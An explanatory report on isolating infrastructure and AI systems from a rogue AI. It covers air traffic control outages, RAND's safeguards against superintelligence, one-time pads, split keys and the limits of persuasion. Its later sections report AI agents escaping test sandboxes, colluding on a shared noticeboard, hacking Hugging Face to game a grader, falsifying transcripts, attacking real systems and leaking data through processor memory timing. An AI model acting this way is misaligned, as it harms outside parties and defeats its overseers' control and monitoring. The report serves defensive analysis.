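If one facility fails, its neighbours can take over. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024) requires facilities to write plans for this and exercise them every year. Officials can move the failed facility's radio frequencies, telephone lines and radar feeds to another facility. That works well after a fire, but moving the feeds requires a network. If the FAA cut the links between centres to stop a rogue AI from spreading, it would disable part of its own backup.

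Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that needs no ground network. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. GAO has found no reports of a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's flight electronics, though those electronics have more and more outside connections.

Pilots recognise a controller on voice radio mainly by the frequency and the way the controller talks, and an AI with a transmitter within range can imitate both. The real controller would often hear a false instruction and correct it, but a few false instructions could still cause confusion when pilots had only the radio to rely on.

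### What the outages show

Air traffic control has lost parts of its equipment often enough to test the fallback. A rogue AI caused none of the outages below.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Effect on flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago regional centre, September 2014 | A contractor's employee set fire to communications equipment | 17 days until normal service | Thousands cancelled |
| US notices to pilots, January 2023 | Contract workers deleted files by mistake | Departures stopped for about 90 minutes | Nearly 10,000 delayed |
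| UK flight plans, August 2023 | Software could not process one valid plan | About six hours without automatic processing | More than 1,500 cancelled that day |
| Newark, April and May 2025 | A data line failed and its backup did not start at once | Up to 90 seconds, twice | Hundreds cancelled or delayed |
| Dallas, September 2025 | Two cut cables | About five hours | More than 530 cancelled by American Airlines alone |
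| US network, November 2026 | A new router set off a flood of messages | Departures stopped for 4 hours 21 minutes | About 12,462 cancelled that day, not all because of the fault |

No aircraft collided in any of them. That is strong evidence that controllers can handle a sudden loss of equipment, including one that affects most of a country.

The Chicago fire destroyed both the old and new communications lines at the centre. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2015) puts the airlines' losses at more than $350 million. Neighbouring centres took over the airspace, and many of Chicago's controllers travelled there to help. The man who set the fire had authorised access to the building because he worked for the company that maintained the lines, so disconnecting the centre from the internet would not have stopped him.

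In January 2023 the FAA lost the system that tells pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Controllers do not need those notices minute by minute, yet losing them halted departures nationwide. People feared a cyberattack until the FAA traced the failure to deleted files (Texas Public Radio, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). An attacker who wanted only to stop flights, not to cause crashes, could target a minor system like this one instead of the well-guarded radar.

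After the outages at Newark, the controllers took longer to recover than the equipment. The controllers, who guide aircraft in and out of the airport from Philadelphia, twice lost their radios and saw their screens go black. Five to seven of them then took trauma leave. The FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour, compared with the usual 38 or 39.

In Dallas, the main and backup data paths failed together. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas airports* reports that the FAA blamed its contractor, L3Harris, for not making sure the backups worked. The FAA found another way to release flights from their gates, but American Airlines' chief operating officer called it extremely slow.

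The November 2026 grounding is the closest of these cases to what a rogue AI might do. On 13 November an L3Harris technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, after a failed attempt in October. A fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself, and the technician, unaware of the fault, forced the installation through. Messages then flooded a backup copper line and spread across the network. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave this account to Congress, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

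L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The manufacturer said the routers "did not fail", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA has found no evidence of a cyberattack.

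The network failure began at about 3.30 p.m., and the FAA stopped departures at 3.54. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres while nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, and controllers used them to guide the aircraft to a landing, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* describes.

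According to all of these accounts, the fault was inside the FAA's private network, so an air gap around that network would not have prevented it. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a flood small enough for an ordinary laptop to produce. A rogue AI that reached one router might not need much skill or computing power to ground the country's flights.

Isolating two sites ended the problem. The network became stable after L3Harris blocked the Arkansas site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA temporarily lost one radar and one radio site but recovered the rest of the network. Being able to isolate any site this way within minutes would be useful.

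These outages are a weaker guide to an attack that corrupts data. In each one, equipment failed or information went missing, and controllers could see that something was wrong. If an AI moved an aircraft's symbol a few miles on the screen, controllers might keep working normally. Comparing separate radars with pilots' reports would catch many such forgeries, unless the AI had tampered with all the radar feeds.

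### What modernisation does to the separation

The oldest American air traffic control equipment happens to be well isolated. Many systems are linked by dedicated wires and have few outside connections, so they are hard to reach remotely. GAO's 2015 report contrasts them with newer systems, which share a network that uses internet protocols, so damage to one can spread to others. But the old equipment has little protection once somebody gets in, and the FAA has to fix each system separately when it learns of a new threat. Shared defences on a modern network are quicker to update.

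The FAA can't realistically keep its old copper lines, because telephone companies are withdrawing the services that run on them. By May 2026 it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 lines, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?*. The agency plans to finish by December 2028 and is moving nearly 30,000 services to the newer type of network. Some of the replacement links use satellites.

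Until then, the FAA has to run old and new equipment together. The router in Arkansas was meant to translate between the two, and its messages overwhelmed the older equipment. Bedford called this "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, as quoted in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic across the US*. A similar router failure in 2009 led the FAA to adopt new safeguards for such work, but Bedford told Congress that they had not been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

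The FAA would also have trouble noticing an intruder. A 2024 audit found that it was not monitoring 62 of 85 groups of air traffic systems in near real time. Officials have since told GAO that 20 of the 62 now have monitoring and 35 still need it. The rest are unsuitable for monitoring, or the FAA has retired them or soon will. The agency is also adopting "zero trust", a design that checks every request for access, even from inside the network. GAO found that the FAA's zero-trust plan fully met three of the seven steps in the government's guidance.

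A modern network could be safer than the old one if the FAA keeps a small part of it separate. Each regional centre could have a few radios and one or two radar feeds on lines that share no router, software or maintenance contractor with the main network. This backup would cost money and sit idle nearly all the time, but it would give controllers enough to land every aircraft if the main network failed or they could no longer trust it.

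### Safe aircraft and stranded passengers

Isolation protects the people in the air if controllers keep some radio and preferably some radar, but it stops most air transport. The grounding in November affected more than 1.5 million passengers, and airlines cancelled thousands more flights the next day because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. A grounding that lasted weeks would also cause some deaths, because some people would drive long distances instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

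This is worthwhile for a few hours, even if the alarm turns out to be false. For longer periods, the FAA would need to choose which flights to keep. Military, police and life-saving flights continued in November. A country isolated for a month could add flights carrying medicines, spare transformer parts and the engineers its power and water companies were waiting for. Controllers could handle a few hundred such flights a day using typed plans and wide spacing.

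## Would isolation hold against a machine far more capable than its designers?

Human attackers have crossed air gaps, opened breakers in Ukraine and shut down a waterworks in Minnesota. Their record is a poor guide to the abilities of a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Such a machine might find ways past isolation that no engineer has thought of, and nobody can test a defence against a superintelligence until one exists.

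Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have looked for defences that do not depend on outwitting the machine. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argues that even a superintelligence has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It builds on *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a report by Geist and Moon that RAND lists under 2025. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that defences based on these limits could block some of an attacker's actions, delay others and expose the attacker while people still have time to respond, though they do not expect perfect containment.

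Security engineers normally start by writing down exactly what an attacker can do, and the two researchers want to do the same for superintelligence. That seems clearly better than assuming it could do anything, which rules out every defence.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strict containment is impossible in principle. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose a perfect harm-checker could always predict whether a program would cause harm, and it was given a program that runs a second program to the end and then opens a dam. To predict whether the dam will open, the checker would have to know whether the second program ever finishes. Turing proved that no checker can know this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot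 exist.

But the proof only rules out a checker that gives the right answer every time. Defenders can refuse anything they can't verify, and the operators of a plant with no incoming cable don't need to predict what an AI would have sent down it. The proof is a good argument against letting a superintelligence act freely while a program monitors it, but a much weaker one against isolation.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

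Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their case with a simplified scenario in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. The researchers give AIvan greater and greater abilities, from finding stored keys (the secret numbers that scramble and unscramble messages) to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding layers of protection.

| Layer | What it stops | What it depends on |
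|---|---|---|
| Keys kept off-line | Theft of the keys over a network | Nobody carrying the keys out or malware in |
| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Eavesdropping on signals from the equipment | No gaps, such as an unfiltered power cable |
| Post-quantum encryption | Known methods of finding the key, even with a quantum computer | Mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard |
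| One-time pad | Finding the message by any calculation at all | Random keys, safe delivery and no reuse |

AIvan needs time, computing power or energy to get through each layer, and each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. The layers add less protection if a single trick defeats several of them. For example, a bribed technician could copy the keys and leave the shielded door open. AIvan could also bypass the encryption by reading the message off Bob's screen through a hidden camera.

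The ability to use new physics is the hardest to plan for, since Alice and Bob can't know whether their shielding would stop an effect they have never heard of. Designers have also overlooked effects of known physics. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by reading neighbouring memory cells so rapidly that the cells holding the data leaked charge. A superintelligence would probably find more of these oversights than people have.

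### Why intelligence cannot break a one-time pad

A one-time pad is a string of random letters, as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. Suppose Alice wants to send a pumping station the order HOLD, and the next four letters on the pad are QMZC. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the order to the matching letter of the pad, subtracting 26 if the total is above 25.

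| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | H (7) | O (14) | L (11) | D (3) |
| Pad | Q (16) | M (12) | Z (25) | C (2) |
| Sent | X (23) | A (0) | K (10) | F (5) |

Bob subtracts the pad from XAKF and gets HOLD. AIvan, who has only XAKF, can try all 456,976 possible four-letter pads. QMZC gives HOLD, but JLGS gives OPEN and FTQM gives SHUT. The results include every possible four-letter message exactly once, and since every pad was equally likely, AIvan can't tell from them which message is the right one.

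The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that, with a pad, seeing the scrambled text *c* does not change the probability of a message *m*. In symbols, P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). If AIvan thought HOLD was 90 per cent likely before seeing the scrambled text, it still does afterwards. More intelligence does not help, because the scrambled text holds no information about the message except its length. Most other ciphers use a key much shorter than the message, so usually only one key produces sensible text, and a fast enough computer could find it.

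The proof requires a truly random pad. If Alice's computer generated the pad from a short starting number, AIvan could try starting numbers until a sensible message appeared. Alice therefore needs a physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise, and must be sure that nobody has tampered with the device that measures it.

Somebody also has to deliver the pad. A station that receives 100 bytes of commands a second would use about 3.2 gigabytes of pad a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. But plugging in the card is a risk, because attackers have nearly always used removable drives to cross air gaps.

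Alice must never use the same part of the pad twice. If she reuses QMZC to send SHUT, it becomes ITTV. Subtracting XAKF from ITTV cancels out the pad and gives 11, 19, 9, 16, the same result as subtracting HOLD from SHUT. AIvan could search the station's short list of commands for two that differ by those amounts. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post by someone who wants to lock an AI inside encryption, invites readers to look for flaws partly because one-time pads failed unexpectedly in the Second World War. Soviet printers had duplicated some pages, and American codebreakers used the repeats to read parts of many messages.

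For a pumping station, preventing forged commands matters more than secrecy. If AIvan guesses that XAKF means HOLD, it can forge a command without learning the pad. It shifts the four letters forward by 11, 19, 9 and 16 places and passes on ITTV, which Bob will read as SHUT. Alice can prevent this with two more secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, which she uses only once. She treats the message as a number *m*, divides *am* + *b* by a large prime number *p*, and sends the remainder with the message as a tag. An attacker who has seen one message and its tag has only a 1 in *p* chance of guessing the right tag for a different message, however powerful its computer is.

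AIvan could still cut the line, so the station needs equipment that does something safe when no message arrives, such as a float switch on the pump.

### Encryption that rests on unproved assumptions

Pads are impractical among strangers. If 1,000 organisations all wanted to write to one another, they would need 499,500 pads, one for each pair. The internet instead relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can scramble a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. This is secure only if certain calculations take impossibly long, such as working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a known result, and nobody has proved that any of these calculations has to be slow.

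In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms. The weaknesses are probably in today's public-key algorithms, because the companies want everyone to move to the American government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace those algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

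The discovery does not mean that encryption has collapsed. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies concluded that AI was not yet an urgent danger to encryption in general. But the two AI companies now plan to finish their own change to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, whereas American and British officials had been aiming to finish theirs by the start of 2031.

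Post-quantum encryption also rests on assumptions, because it relies on problems that no known method can solve quickly, even on a quantum computer. An AI might discover a new method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. They also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for parties that already share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), notes that the HAWK attack is easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can watch it recover the keys.

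Green is fairly optimistic. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, since the world is still choosing its new ones. He thinks the mathematical problems that survive AI's attacks will deserve more trust, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or the world turns out to be "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where secure public-key encryption does not exist but people who already share a key can still protect their messages.

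Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers only limited reassurance, because an AI can outperform people at a problem without solving it perfectly. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that the theory's results mostly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly, so a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity leave out extra computing resources and the large returns that a small advantage can bring.

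This uncertainty affects some forms of isolation much more than others. Unlike a missing cable or a data diode, an encrypted link across a telephone company's network depends on mathematical assumptions, and so do the digital signatures that staff check before carrying a software update into an isolated plant. An AI that could forge a supplier's signature could get staff to carry in its own program through the normal procedure. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a utility that changes its encryption should also change any passwords it sent under the old system.

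### Persuading the people who hold the keys

An AI might find it easier to get access through a person than to break the isolation itself. It could offer money, threaten to publish a secret, or pose as the plant manager. Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge this risk but point out that persuasion may fail and that anyone who refuses can report the attempt. *The Power of Intelligence* similarly argues that there are limits to how well any mind, however capable, can predict a human brain.

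That helps if the AI has to win over one particular person. It helps less if persuading any one of several thousand employees would be enough, because the AI could approach all of them and a failed attempt might look like ordinary fraud. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would not release it, and some of them did. He never published the transcripts, so the games are weak evidence about what persuaded them, but they do show that people who are sure they would refuse can still give in.

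A two-person rule, like the one missile crews follow, stops anyone from carrying out a dangerous action alone. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each person independently, it would have a 1 per cent chance of persuading both. But people in the same building tend to believe the same false things. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that a forged order fooled everyone at once, the AI's overall chance of success would rise to about 6 per cent.

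| People who must agree | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| One | 14.5% |
| Two | 5.95% |
| Three | 5.1% |
| Ten | 5.0% |

Adding a second person helps a lot here, but adding a tenth makes hardly any difference. To reduce the remaining 5 per cent, the site needs people who check the order independently, for example by phoning different officials on numbers they already have.

Splitting a secret applies the same idea to a key. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random number, 3, and gives three people 7 + 3, 7 + 6 and 7 + 9, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Their shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first person, holding 10, learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 10 fits some choice of random number. A superintelligence with only that share would learn nothing either, for the same reason that AIvan could learn nothing from XAKF. Any two people can work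 out the key together. The first two subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which counts as 3 in this arithmetic, and 10 − 3 is 7. Real systems use an enormous prime instead of 11.

A split key is vulnerable when its holders combine their parts, because whoever controls the computer they use can copy it. A manager could also lose access to the plant in an emergency if two of the three holders are ill or out of reach. Splitting a key also does not help if honest people use it for the wrong purpose, as a president might after believing a forged missile warning.

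*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) warns that organisations still struggle to manage human insiders after decades of trying, and that they understand AI insiders even less. A company no longer has a two-person rule against AI if it lets an AI act as one of the two people.

### What if nobody notices the escape?

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the on-line supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would hide its plans until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. They also doubt that the operators would be vigilant, because they say AI companies have already caught models planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident.

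This is a serious objection to any defence that starts with an alarm, including the emergency disconnection that CI Fortify asks operators to rehearse. It also weakens the case for delaying an attacker. Delay helps only if defenders use the time to respond, and they can't respond to an AI they haven't detected, even if it takes a year to get past a barrier.

The objection applies less to permanent isolation, because a data diode blocks commands even from an AI that nobody knows about. But the isolation must be in place before the AI gets in, and the AI must not have tampered with the equipment at the factory. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is also strongest for an AI that is already far more capable than people when it escapes. A less capable one might act too early and fail visibly, which would give its developers a warning if they were willing to treat it as one.

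Defenders may not have enough time to prepare. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), but controllers in waterworks last for decades. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

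AI could speed up the work. The same companies, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), described a "defenders' window" in which AI helps to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* goes further, arguing that AI could make practical some security policies that would take people too much labour. A company might, for instance, have every administrator's command reviewed before it takes effect. But the reviewing AI would then be a target, and if it were as capable as the AI it guarded against, the company would need a reason to trust the reviewer that it lacked for the other AI. Such help is safest where people or simple programs can check the result, as when an AI finds a flaw and an engineer confirms it.

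### One message and a whole society

Alice and Bob have an unusually easy problem because they know each other, can meet to exchange a pad, and can stop writing if they suspect something. A country has millions of connections, many between strangers, and its hospitals and food suppliers can't stop dealing with the outside world whenever something looks odd.

Even very good protection fails somewhere if there are enough sites to protect. Suppose a country has 10,000 important sites, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a superintelligence out for a year. About ten would still fail, and the chance that all 10,000 hold is roughly 1 in 22,000. A flaw shared by many sites could cause far more failures at once. That makes it important to limit what an intruder can do at any one site, with relief valves and float switches, and to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others.

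A superintelligence might also do harm without entering an isolated system. It could cut off a waterworks' supply of treatment chemicals by placing false orders, or hire people to block the delivery road. It could design a weapon that has nothing to do with infrastructure.

Vermeer is much less hopeful about an AI that has already spread around the world. In a November 2025 RAND paper on technical ways to counter a rogue AI, Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in that case. This is consistent with the argument about AIvan, because that argument concerns a single channel that people have had time to prepare.

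One-time pads and split keys are worth the trouble on a few links where a forged message would be disastrous and the people at both ends can meet to exchange keys, such as the line officials would use to order a national grid to split into independent sections. Most waterworks would gain more from removing the modem that connects their control systems to the outside.

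## Can a dangerous AI be kept off-line where it is built and tested?

Developers could isolate the AI itself instead of everything it might attack. Under this approach, called off-line containment, they build and test a system on computers with no route to the internet, so that a rogue AI could damage only what is isolated with it. The United States has tens of thousands of waterworks to protect, but only a few companies train the most capable models, in a limited number of data centres.

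The developer still has to move several things across that boundary.

| What crosses | Why it has to | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data, going in | Models learn from enormous collections of text | The data may contain working passwords or planted instructions |
| Software, going in | Researchers change their programs all day | The server that supplies the software may become a way out |
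| Results, going out | The system is useless without them | People may install harmful code or follow harmful advice |
| People, both ways | Somebody has to run and repair the machines | The AI may persuade or deceive them |

Training data can be brought to an off-line system on disks. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and fits on three large disks. Moving software and results is harder because researchers constantly exchange them with the machines. A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, could carry the results out, but it would also block an order to stop from coming in.

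### Early proposals for a sealed computer

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak the data it works on. He pointed out that a program could signal through side effects not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer.

Eric Drexler, best known for writing about nanotechnology, argued that people could confine machines cleverer than themselves and examine their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in 1993. He compared the AI to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and would eventually offer helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers objected more generally that an AI is useful only if people can at least observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them.

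Keeping an AI off-line cannot isolate it completely if people use its output, but developers can choose how much influence to allow by restricting what it produces. An AI that outputs only mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks, has little room to manipulate anyone. Developers mostly want code, though, and if engineers install thousands of lines of it on connected machines, it can do things there that the AI could not do while off-line.

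### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be off-line. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

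Each agent worked in a sandbox, an enclosed software environment on shared computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install ordinary software, so every sandbox could contact an internal server that fetched software from outside. This was the "internet off" setting that Erik Vaughan criticised. Unlike an air gap, it left a route to the internet in place, and only software rules kept the agents from using it. The agents found flaws in the server that let them send their own requests through it.

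They had been misusing the server for two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around then, an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server; an alert goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
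| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; staff discover the break-in and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents are back on the internet early the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

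Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared noticeboard that one agent had set up on the server on 8 July, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 joined the attack. The version that Redwood Research published adds that, of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

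The agents got in by using passwords that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left in public, together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took passwords for its internal network and messaging system. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

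The agents were trying to cheat on a test that they could not pass honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the noticeboard were from that group. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But the agents assumed that an automated marker would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked, though OpenAI's report puts more weight on the theft of solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the answers would have passed.

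Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to calling this an AI going rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools says in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Cools is right that OpenAI was responsible for the test and its safeguards. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together, so they were acting outside its control.

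The investigation has gaps. OpenAI set its terms and limited it largely to a single week, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they used AI models for much of the analysis, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said those models tended to treat whatever the agents had written as true. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its markers and monitors. It is unclear whether METR and OpenAI were looking at the same logs.

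An air gap around the whole test environment would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from taking over the software server, or from getting into one of OpenAI's own groups of research machines, as they did on 19 July. On the same day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also overlooked several warnings. The company estimates, in hindsight, that the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But detection is of little use if staff then let the test continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June.

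### Tests with the internet left on

Agents in several other tests did not have to break out, because their test environments were already connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth in August. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's later assessment, its Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

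One of these cases was the malicious file that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it recognised that the accounts were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed that case, and a second search covered 481 million.

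Anthropic at first treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It judged the model's behaviour more harshly after rerunning the episode with the malicious file and changing the evidence the model saw. When given stronger hints that the systems were real, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

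Telling a model that it is in a simulation is a poor substitute for disconnecting it, and may be worse than saying nothing, because it gives the model an excuse. That excuse can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed this case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nobody real was at risk. The company believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the connection had been off as planned.

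Other developers have had similar trouble. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a Meta test also reached real organisations, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In May METR had already listed 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping a sandbox, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

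Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. The test therefore provides little evidence about containment, although it is sometimes grouped with these incidents.

### OpenAI moves its training off-line

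OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September, this time during training. By then its agents were using a stored copy of the web instead of the real one. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that one agent, which had to find information about a person from biographical clues, began testing its network connection when its searches turned up nothing. The service that looks up internet addresses could still contact the outside world, and the agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It asked for the capital of France to check that the route worked, received the right answer and sent 18 more questions. In four of them, it asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a wider connection.

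An alert went off. Staff had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The escape seems to have done no damage, but it disproved OpenAI's assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was part of the company's safety case, the written argument that a training run is safe to carry out. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool-using work on its most capable models, and restarted on 1 October.

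After the July attack, OpenAI had kept a few connections to services for measurements, logs and logins. During the pause, it set teams of its own models to look for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access for all its most advanced models during training. It added, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that its test agents had found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That wording does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have detected.

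The test agents also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate a program from the real computer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some communicated without any network link by changing data in a processor's fast memory and timing how long it took to load. Lampson had described this type of leak half a century earlier. OpenAI has fixed several of the flaws and now monitors for agents that try to collaborate.

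OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment: sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut off an entire cluster of computers. The new arrangement is probably much stronger than the one that failed in July, but it falls short of an air gap because such perimeters depend mostly on configuration. OpenAI writes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

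### What an air gap would cost a developer

After the Hugging Face attack, people kept asking OpenAI's engineers why they did not simply unplug the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. The engineer replied that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Adler said that disconnecting the data centres would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

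If, for example, 2,000 researchers each sent five changes a day to an air-gapped site, staff would have to carry in and inspect 10,000 items. If each item took five minutes, the work would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour days. A large AI company could afford their wages. The delay would be a bigger problem, since a researcher who now corrects a mistake in a minute might have to wait hours. The company would also need whole buildings to itself, because cloud providers normally use a network to manage the computers they rent out.

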